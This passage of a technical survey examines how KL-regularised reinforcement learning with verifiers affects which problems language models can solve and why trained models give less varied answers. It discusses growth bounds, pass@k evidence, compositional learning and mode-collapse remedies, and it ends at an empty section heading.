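The limit on growth mentioned earlier follows from the tilted formula, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The denominator $Z$ is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1 too. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

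The table shows this limit for several penalties, along with the optimal accuracy on a problem that the reference model solves one time in a million.

| β | Largest possible growth | Optimal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 55 times | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | over 10⁴³ times | over 99.99% |

The bound restricts training severely at $\beta=0.25$ but has practically no effect at $\beta=0.01$, and reasoning runs often use an even weaker KL penalty or none.

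The formula's other limit is that a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. This matters little for language models, since they give every response some probability. But a model that gives a proof a probability of $10^{-30}$ will never write it in practice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore ask whether the chance of solving a question exceeds some small threshold, and training can change whether it does.

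### The cost of a first success

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its first correct answer takes $1/p$ samples on average. If $p$ is one in a million and GRPO draws 16 responses each time the problem comes up, the problem would have to come up about 62,500 times before a response was correct. Until then, the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

It is also hard to show that a model can't solve a problem. After $n$ failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below roughly $3/n$. For 8,192 failures, Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.037%, or about one success in 2,700 tries. If the reference model succeeded at that rate, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would solve the problem 89% of the time. The formula therefore allows a trained model to be reliable on a problem that its reference model failed thousands of times.

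### What learning theory says about data and computation

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much reward data an ideal learner needs. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a prompt, gives a response and receives a reward. Its regret is the sum of its shortfalls from the optimum over all rounds. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. With the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order

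$$\frac{d}{\beta}\,\log(N T),$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers possible and $d$, the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can surprise it. The true reward function must be one of the $N$. The learner follows a principle called optimism, which means that it treats responses it knows little about as better than they look, and so tries them.

The shortfall identity explains the improvement. If the learner's estimate of the reward is off by $\delta$, its policy's divergence from the optimum is about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta^2)$ and its shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta)$. Estimation errors usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so the shortfall shrinks like $1/t$, and its sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be as large as the error itself, and the sum grows like $\sqrt{T}$.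 The advantage fades as the penalty weakens, since the bound contains a factor of $1/\beta$.

The result needs no coverage condition, so it holds even if the reference model almost never gives a good response. That sounds like a way round the cost of a first success, but the theorem counts rewards and leaves out computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count both. They define the coverage coefficient as

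$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which is the growth factor of the response that has to grow most. It can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. With a verifier and a weak penalty, it is about $1/p$ on the hardest prompt.

Foster and colleagues consider algorithms that can learn about the model only by sampling from it. They construct a problem with one hidden good response and prove that any such algorithm must either request at least an eighth as many rewards as there are possible responses or draw at least on the order of $\min\{C,\,e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$ samples. This version of the result assumes that the policy has enough adjustable parameters. Clever exploration can therefore reduce the number of rewards requested, but in the worst case the algorithm must still draw this many samples.

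The same paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the reference model but obtains rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. The number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on $C$, while the number of samples grows in proportion to $C$. This is useful when each reward takes an expert's time. It helps less when the verifier is a program that runs quickly, because then sampling takes most of the compute. PPO and similar methods learn from whatever they sample, without this selection step, so finding rare solutions requires many rewards as well as many samples.

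The same paper offers one way to reduce the sampling. Under stronger assumptions about the optimal policy, an algorithm that explores one step at a time needs good coverage of each step but not of the whole response. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model takes each one correctly one time in ten. A complete solution then appears on average once in ten billion samples. If the learner could tell after each step whether that step was correct, it would need only about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

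The lower bound applies to a problem that gives no clues to the hidden answer. In mathematics and programming, success on one problem may teach a model something useful for another, so experiments are needed to find out how much the bound matters there.

### Base models at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as the number of tries grew. With 128 tries per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version on the Minerva mathematics benchmark.

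They also followed one run in detail, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

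The tilted formula doesn't predict the falling columns. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it can't lower pass@$k$ for any $k$. The formula's limits on growth can't have caused the losses either, since Yue and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. (When they added one with $\beta=0.001$, pass@128 was much lower still.) Something in the optimisation must therefore be making answers less varied, which the next section discusses.

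The run was also too short for training to find many new solutions. If each step used 128 problems with 8 responses each, as the settings suggest, each training problem received about 230 responses over 450 steps. The base model failed all 256 attempts on about a third of those problems, so many of them may never have produced a reward. Increasing the responses per problem at each step from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, even though that run had fewer steps.

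Limited training hardly reduced coverage. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and on the 821 new problems the trained models' pass@256 scores ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. These results are better evidence that RLVR rarely adds to the problems a model can solve than that it always removes some.

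The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the problems it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The sample is small, but it shows that the base model's successes weren't all guesses. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, which showed the same pattern, because a solution has to pass every test.

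Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can increase coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data set with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. These results fit the theory, since the optimum of supervised fine-tuning, unlike that of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, doesn't depend on the pretrained model.

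If the base model already has the solutions, better sampling should find them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) favoured responses that the base model considers highly probable, and got reasoning comparable to that of RL-trained models without further training. This is the sharpening described in the section on self-correction, applied at inference time. The result suggests that much of the usual gain in pass@1 requires no new solutions. It can't show that training never finds new solutions, because the method favours probable responses and rare solutions are improbable.

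### Much longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL tested whether more training would let a model reach solutions that the reference model almost never produces. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over a series of runs, with $\beta=0.0001$. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

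Wu and colleagues compared two versions of this model with the starting model, using up to 16,384 responses per question. Three of the puzzle types show the range of results.

| Puzzle | Base, one try | ProRL, one try | Larger k | Base, larger k | ProRL, larger k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

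RLVR can make rare successes much more common, as it did on the dice puzzles. The base model solved 2% of them with eight tries per puzzle and 36% with 256, so correct answers were uncommon but within reach of training. After training, the model solved all of them with 32 tries.

Across all the benchmarks, the newer version solved 48 questions that the base model never did, and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Some turnover is due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in $n$ tries on average, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it in $n$ tries, and the same chance that only the second does. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and here the losses are 3.6 times the gains. On three kinds of puzzle, though, including one that involves colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the older version was still ahead of the base model at the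 largest $k$ that Wu and colleagues tried.

Some of the losses at very large $k$ are hard to interpret, because pass@$k$ on short numerical answers then reveals little about reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 tries and the older ProRL model solved 83.3%, but random guessing would solve more than 99.9%. A model that spreads its guesses widely therefore has an advantage, and ProRL's final answers were much less varied than the base model's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can pass faulty reasoning, and that even rare verifier mistakes matter with this many samples.

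### Building new solutions from known skills

Another weakness of ordinary benchmarks is that nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using made-up functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned to compute individual functions, such as $f(x)$ or $g(x)$. Reinforcement learning on compositions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions, longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task whose individual operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a comment on the paper, the team adds that the trained model's lead in pass@$k$ may shrink on easy problems as $k$ grows, but widens on difficult ones.

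Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, such as replacing "ae" with "c". The reinforcement learning task was to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, with a reward only for the final symbol. At difficulty 1, the usual one-step replacements fit within that limit. Each later level required one more step, so from level 2 onwards the model had to find shortcuts.

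With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the problems at level 1, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After training with GRPO, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 with 16 tries. During training, it first got better at single replacements, then learned to combine several into one. For example, after learning that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps began to appear after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

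Training included only levels 1 to 3. If training affected each prompt separately, as the formula assumes, performance at levels 4 and 5 would not have changed. It improved because a shortcut that earned rewards on easier strings generalised to harder ones. There were 16 problems at each level, so the failures at level 4 put the base model's average success rate there below about one in 5,500. Under the formula, training with a weak penalty can easily reach solutions that rare.

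Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training on the model's own correct solutions, which with a weak penalty has nearly the same theoretical optimum as GRPO. The model improved faster than with GRPO at first, then levelled off. The difference seems to come from the optimisation. A solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right symbol, and fine-tuning copies that step too. GRPO compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, so steps that are more common in the incorrect ones become less likely.

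The same pattern appeared in a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, trained to simplify logical circuits. The demonstrations given to the starting model covered only single-step simplifications. At the four levels that required shortcuts, it rarely solved a circuit within 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 tries, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that no training problem had required.

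In both experiments, the problems are hard because length is limited. Given more space, the starting model might have solved many of them by its usual method. The results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, but weaker evidence that it lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not.

The small transformer never reliably developed shortcuts when its pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive simplifying steps. This was true even when the data contained as many simplifying steps in total as the data of a model that did develop shortcuts.

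### When composition fails

Other experiments found much less composition. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills until they often scored above 69% on each, then tested them on problems that required two skills together. The models usually failed, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. This is consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who trained on compositions as well as the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks improved the individual skills as well, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

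*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. It used chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning worked well if the model had seen two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning. If it had not, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The starting success rate may explain this. If a model gets each part of a chain right one time in ten, it solves one two-part chain in 100 but only one five-part chain in 100,000. A few examples of chaining could raise the rate enough for some attempts to earn a reward.

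A model that learns to solve short chains of problems also seems to get better at longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained four models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. These are averages over eight responses, so we can't tell from them whether the base models could have solved the same chains with more tries.

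How readily training reaches a solution depends on the solution's structure as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. Trained models generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen arrangements of operations. They learned solutions that split into two parts of similar size before those that required one long sequence of dependent steps, and they remained unreliable on some of the sequential ones.

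### Reaching rare solutions in steps

Suppose a problem requires two ideas, and the model produces each of them independently one time in 1,000. It will solve the problem about once in a million tries. If the training set also contains easier problems that each require only one of the ideas, the model will solve those about once in 1,000 tries, and training can make each idea common. Once the model produces each idea half the time, it will solve the hard problem one time in four, even if it has never earned a reward on that problem.

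This kind of progress can reconcile the two sides of the dispute. The final solution may be extremely rare under the original reference model, even though the next success is never extremely rare under the policy at each stage. This progress depends on on-policy sampling, which lets the model search from its current policy, and on shared parameters, which let it apply what it learns on one problem to another. The KL penalty provides neither. Progress stops when the next step is too rare for the model to find, which may be why training on isolated skills or long chains alone sometimes fails.

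A curriculum arranges training so that the gaps are small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Another option is to show the model the beginning of a known solution and let it write the rest. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* for problems on which every sampled response failed. If a solution has ten steps and the model takes each one correctly a quarter of the time, it succeeds about once in a million tries from the start, but once in 64 when given the first seven steps.

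Revealing more of the solution makes success more likely, but it also adds text that the model would not have written itself, which may be hard to learn from. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues measure this mismatch by the KL divergence from the responses used in training to the filtered model, and adjust how much of the solution they reveal during training to keep the divergence small. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method had the highest pass@12 of those they compared, at 67.3% for Qwen3-4B and 70.0% for Qwen3-8B. The supplied steps come from outside the model, so the growth bound and the number of samples needed for the original prompt no longer apply.

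ProRL periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory, $m$ rounds of training with a reset between rounds multiply the odds of success by $e^{m/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.25$, a problem that the model initially solves once in a million attempts would reach an accuracy of 0.005% after one round, 0.3% after two, 14% after three and 90% after four. A single round with $\beta$ divided by four has exactly the same optimum as those four rounds, so resets add nothing that a smaller $\beta$ would not.

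The growth bound was not holding ProRL back either, since at $\beta=0.0001$ the limit is $e^{10{,}000}$. Yet *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss and that resetting the reference model restored progress. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier updates, and several came with new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt, so it is unclear how much the new reference model contributed.

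The most striking solutions so far are frontier models' proofs of open mathematical conjectures, which OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). To tell whether reinforcement learning made these proofs possible, we would need to know how often the same model found them before that stage of training. OpenAI does not appear to have published that rate, or enough about the training to estimate it.

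## Why do trained models give less varied answers than the theory predicts?

With a 0/1 verifier, the tilted distribution keeps the reference model's ratios among correct answers at every value of $\beta$. A model that colours a graph correctly in six ways before training should still use all six afterwards, in the same proportions. In practice, trained models tend to settle on one or two. Researchers call this mode collapse, and they disagree about whether the cause is the objective, the limits of the network or the way training searches for the optimum. When a verifier supplies the reward, most of the evidence suggests that the search is the cause.

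### Measuring variety

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions. A program checks whether each response is correct and also which solution it gives. They measure variety by the probability that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions:

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

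where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution $c$. Take the two correct answers A and B from the earlier table, whose reference probabilities were 0.08 and 0.02. Their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the variety is 0.32. Ideal training would keep it at 0.32 however much accuracy rises.

In practice, training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem reduced the variety of its answers to new problems in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, it did so for as few as 22. In a larger check on two of the five kinds of problem, with 64 responses per problem, Dr. GRPO lowered variety in all 30 runs across three models.

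Frontier models also give answers with little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning reduced the variety, because the model's answers may already have been this similar before that stage.

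### A narrow target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, puts the cause in the target distribution. With a weak penalty, the exponential in the ratio formula turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability, such as a factor of about $10^{43}$ for a gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$. Suppose $y_2$ is the better answer but $y_1$ is more common in the reference model. The two are equally probable in the target when

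$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In one simulation, the two answers had rewards of 1 and 0.75, and the reference model gave the worse answer 6.7 times as often as the better one. The formula predicts that the two answers are equally likely at $\beta=0.132$, and the trained policies did switch from mostly giving the worse answer to mostly giving the better one between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. Both answers are common only in a small range of $\beta$, and at $\beta=0.05$ the target already favours the better one by 22 to 1.

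*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty rules out collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. The probabilities are above zero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will in practice never be sampled.

When answers have equal rewards, the target keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, so any imbalance between them remains. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be common. Dymetman starts from the same formula but treats this distribution, the filtered model, as the ideal result. Neither view explains why variety should fall during training with a 0/1 verifier.

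GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried several KL penalties and random seeds, and all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. A strong enough initial preference could explain those runs. But the theory's target ratio of 1s to 2s was the same in every run, so that preference can't also explain the run that kept both answers, or any that settled on 2.

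### When the network cannot match the target

Dymetman attributes the reduced variety to misspecification, meaning that the trainable model can't represent the target. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the verifier accepts the 9 whose first and last tokens match. The reference model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its sequences are correct. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it, so it has to choose the last token without direct information about the first.

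With so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate the objective and its gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. Entropy starts at about 3.1 nats, and the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats.

| β | Entropy of trained policy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
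| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At $\beta=0.2$ the policy mostly copies the previous token, which guarantees a match. At $\beta=0.1$ it produces almost nothing except 000. Dymetman argues that when $\beta$ is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs any increase in divergence, and the most accurate policies the network can represent are concentrated.

Misspecification explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A bigram policy can be fully accurate only if the middle token determines the first, so a fully accurate one can produce at most three sequences. It can still mix 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. That mixture is as accurate as always giving 000 and diverges less from the reference model, so it scores higher at every $\beta$, and gradient ascent must have failed to find it.

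Dymetman's second run supports this reading. It repeated the experiment with a policy that could represent the target exactly, and the policy still collapsed at small $\beta$. The collapse was much milder when training started from the solution for a moderate $\beta$, so the result depended on where training started.

Misspecification can also turn equal rewards into unequal ones. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 60% of the time. If training could raise the probability of exactly the successful attempts, the target with a weak penalty would split the two methods 60 to 40. But suppose the network can learn which method to use but not how to avoid the failures within each one. The methods then have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the best available policy uses the first one 95% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and practically always at $\beta=0.01$. This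 is the exponential effect that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, and it occurs here even though the verifier gives only 0 or 1.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies and give each a fixed reward. They prove that if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This holds whether the penalty is a KL divergence or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their experiments on competition mathematics, GRPO runs with either penalty still ended in a sudden loss of accuracy.

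### Gradient ascent favours common answers

The idealised path in the section on reasoning keeps the ratios among correct answers fixed, but it relies on the natural gradient. Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently even when it is exact. Suppose each response has its own logit, and there is no penalty. The logit of response $y$ then changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-R)$, where $R$ is the current accuracy. For two correct responses this gives

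$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=(1-R)\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big).$$

During training, the more common of two correct answers becomes more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. If correct answers A and B start with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and we treat all the incorrect answers as one response, the ratio of A to B grows from 4:1 to 27:1 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to 88:1 at 99%.

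A KL penalty pushes the ratio back towards 4:1, but the same factor $\pi(y)$ multiplies its effect on each response, so an answer that has become rare recovers very slowly. This is probably why Dymetman's second policy got stuck at small $\beta$, where the penalty was also weak.

### Random drift

Real training adds sampling noise. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied its effect on the task of finding a path between two nodes of a graph, which has many correct answers. They fine-tuned a one-layer transformer on random paths through a graph of 100 nodes, then applied policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one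 path for each pair of nodes. Test accuracy also fell as the variety disappeared.

Wang and colleagues consider a policy that no longer makes mistakes. Each update raises the logits of the steps the model happened to sample and lowers the others. The expected change in every logit is zero, but the random changes still reduce variety. Suppose there are two valid next steps, each with a probability of 50%, and one update moves their logits apart by 1. One step's probability rises to 73% and the other's falls to 27%, with each step equally likely to gain. The average probability of each step is still 50%, but the policy is less even whichever one gains. Both steps earn the same reward, so training doesn't correct the imbalance. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected KL divergence from an even distribution to the policy never decreases.

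The theorem assumes that every correct answer produces an update. Under GRPO, a group produces no update when all its answers are correct, so this kind of drift stops at perfect accuracy. But before that point, GRPO also reinforces whichever correct answers it happens to sample.

Drift and the gradient's bias towards common answers strengthen each other. d'Aliberti and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a solution with a small early lead appears in more samples, receives more reinforcement and so appears more often still. As a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero, which makes it hard to recover. The feedback loop also explains how runs with the same target can settle on different answers.

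Wang and colleagues have a second theorem, on what a KL penalty changes. At any point where training has settled, each possible next step $k$ has either zero probability or a probability

$$\pi(k)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{v(k)/\beta},$$

where $v(k)$ is the chance that a path taking that step turns out to be valid. A valid step that the base model often takes can't shrink towards zero while this formula holds. The cost is that a valid step the base model rarely takes can't become very common either. In their experiments, a larger $\beta$ preserved more distinct paths and lowered training accuracy. The theorem still allows for collapse, because a policy that has dropped a valid step completely also meets its condition.

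### A stronger penalty

If a weak penalty lets the policy move away from the target, a stronger one should keep it closer. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared this with replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. At $\beta=0.3$, results differed greatly between the task of choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits and the task of choosing a sequence of steps that solves an equation.

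| Task | Method | Variety | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack planning | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Snack planning | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Equation solving | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Equation solving | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The tilted formula can explain both results. In snack planning, where the penalty was strong, variety barely changed with training, from about 0.91 to 0.931, as the theory predicts. The formula also predicts low accuracy in equation solving for a model that seldom succeeds before training. At $\beta=0.3$, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by only 28, so a model that starts with one success in 1,000 tries would reach a success rate of about 2.7%, which corresponds to a pass@8 of 0.20.

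A strong penalty therefore works when the reference model is already varied and fairly accurate. On hard problems, it prevents collapse mainly because it keeps the model from learning. In graph colouring, none of the six penalty values matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

### A different divergence

Another proposal is to replace the usual divergence, often called the reverse KL, with the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions. The term "forward KL" refers to two different methods.

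One method changes the penalty from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. With a reference success rate of 0.1 and $\beta=0.25$, the optimal accuracy is 78% instead of 86%, and answer A is still four times as common as B. The new penalty has no advantage in variety at the optimum.

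The forward penalty could still help during training. It changes a response's logit at the rate $\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\pi(y))$, which stays substantial when the policy has almost dropped a response that the reference model often gives. Experimental results are mixed on whether this matters in practice. According to Dymetman, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) found that forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon alternatives improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that the forward version kept entropy higher than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither penalty was enough by itself when the task was to output 1 or 2.

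The other method keeps the filtered model as the target but measures the policy's distance from it by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Minimising this divergence amounts to fine-tuning on correct responses sampled from the reference model. The divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any correct response, so it strongly favours policies that can produce all of them. In Dymetman's toy problem, the best bigram policy by this measure could still produce all nine correct sequences but was right only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

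Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs between the forward and reverse KL. According to Dymetman, a co-author, settings closer to the forward KL gave more varied answers but lower precision. All divergences in the family have the same optimum if the network can represent the target. Otherwise, the choice of divergence determines how much precision the model gives up for variety.

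*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies the forward-KL idea to each group of sampled responses. It sets a target in which each response's probability is proportional to its reward, then moves the policy towards it. On text versions of hard optimisation problems, the method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Because the target covers only sampled responses, the method can't directly restore a solution that the model no longer produces.

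### Changing the reward or the training data

If the target is too narrow, a developer can write a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues pick a common, high-reward answer $z$ as an anchor and replace the reward of every answer $y$ above a quality threshold with

$$r(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

Putting this into the tilted formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all the good answers become equally probable. In the example with A and B at $\beta=0.25$, B would earn 1.35 instead of 1. Many runs trained this way on the 1-or-2 task gave both answers about equally often. The results were less clear on open-ended questions, where the number of distinct answers was 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 3.96 for GRPO, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

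An even spread over correct responses isn't always desirable. If any text that ends in the right answer counts as correct, far more ways to write a solution are strange than sensible, so an even target would put most of its probability on strange ones. The method is better suited to tasks with a short list of distinct answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. A rare success then counts for more, which offsets how seldom it appears. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets how closely the policy follows the reference model.

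Replay breaks the feedback loop directly, without changing the reward, because the model keeps training on solutions it has stopped sampling. Across the five tasks, adding replay to Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B raised average variety from 0.004 to 0.372 and pass@8 by 34 percentage points. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried replaying each solution in proportion to how often the model found it. Weighting solutions equally instead produced about 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight responses, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

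These comparisons are the best evidence about the cause of the collapse. With the same verifier, the same network could be both more accurate and more varied than ordinary training had made it, so neither the network's limits nor the 0/1 reward can have forced it to become so narrow. But replay preserves only what the model has already found, and it made little difference to snack planning in a single pair of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

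Replay also helped on ordinary mathematics problems, where only the final answer counts. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7%, and adding replay raised it to 85.0%. Replay also raised accuracy on a single try from 26.1% to 33.9%.

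## Is the KL penalty needed, and is it computed as the theory assumes?

Liu, Chen and colleagues left the KL penalty out when they designed Dr. GRPO. Many developers of reasoning models also omit it, and their models still improve. At $\beta=0$, however, the tilted formula no longer determines a single best policy. When developers keep the penalty, their code often computes a different gradient from that of the objective the theory analyses.

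### Training without the penalty

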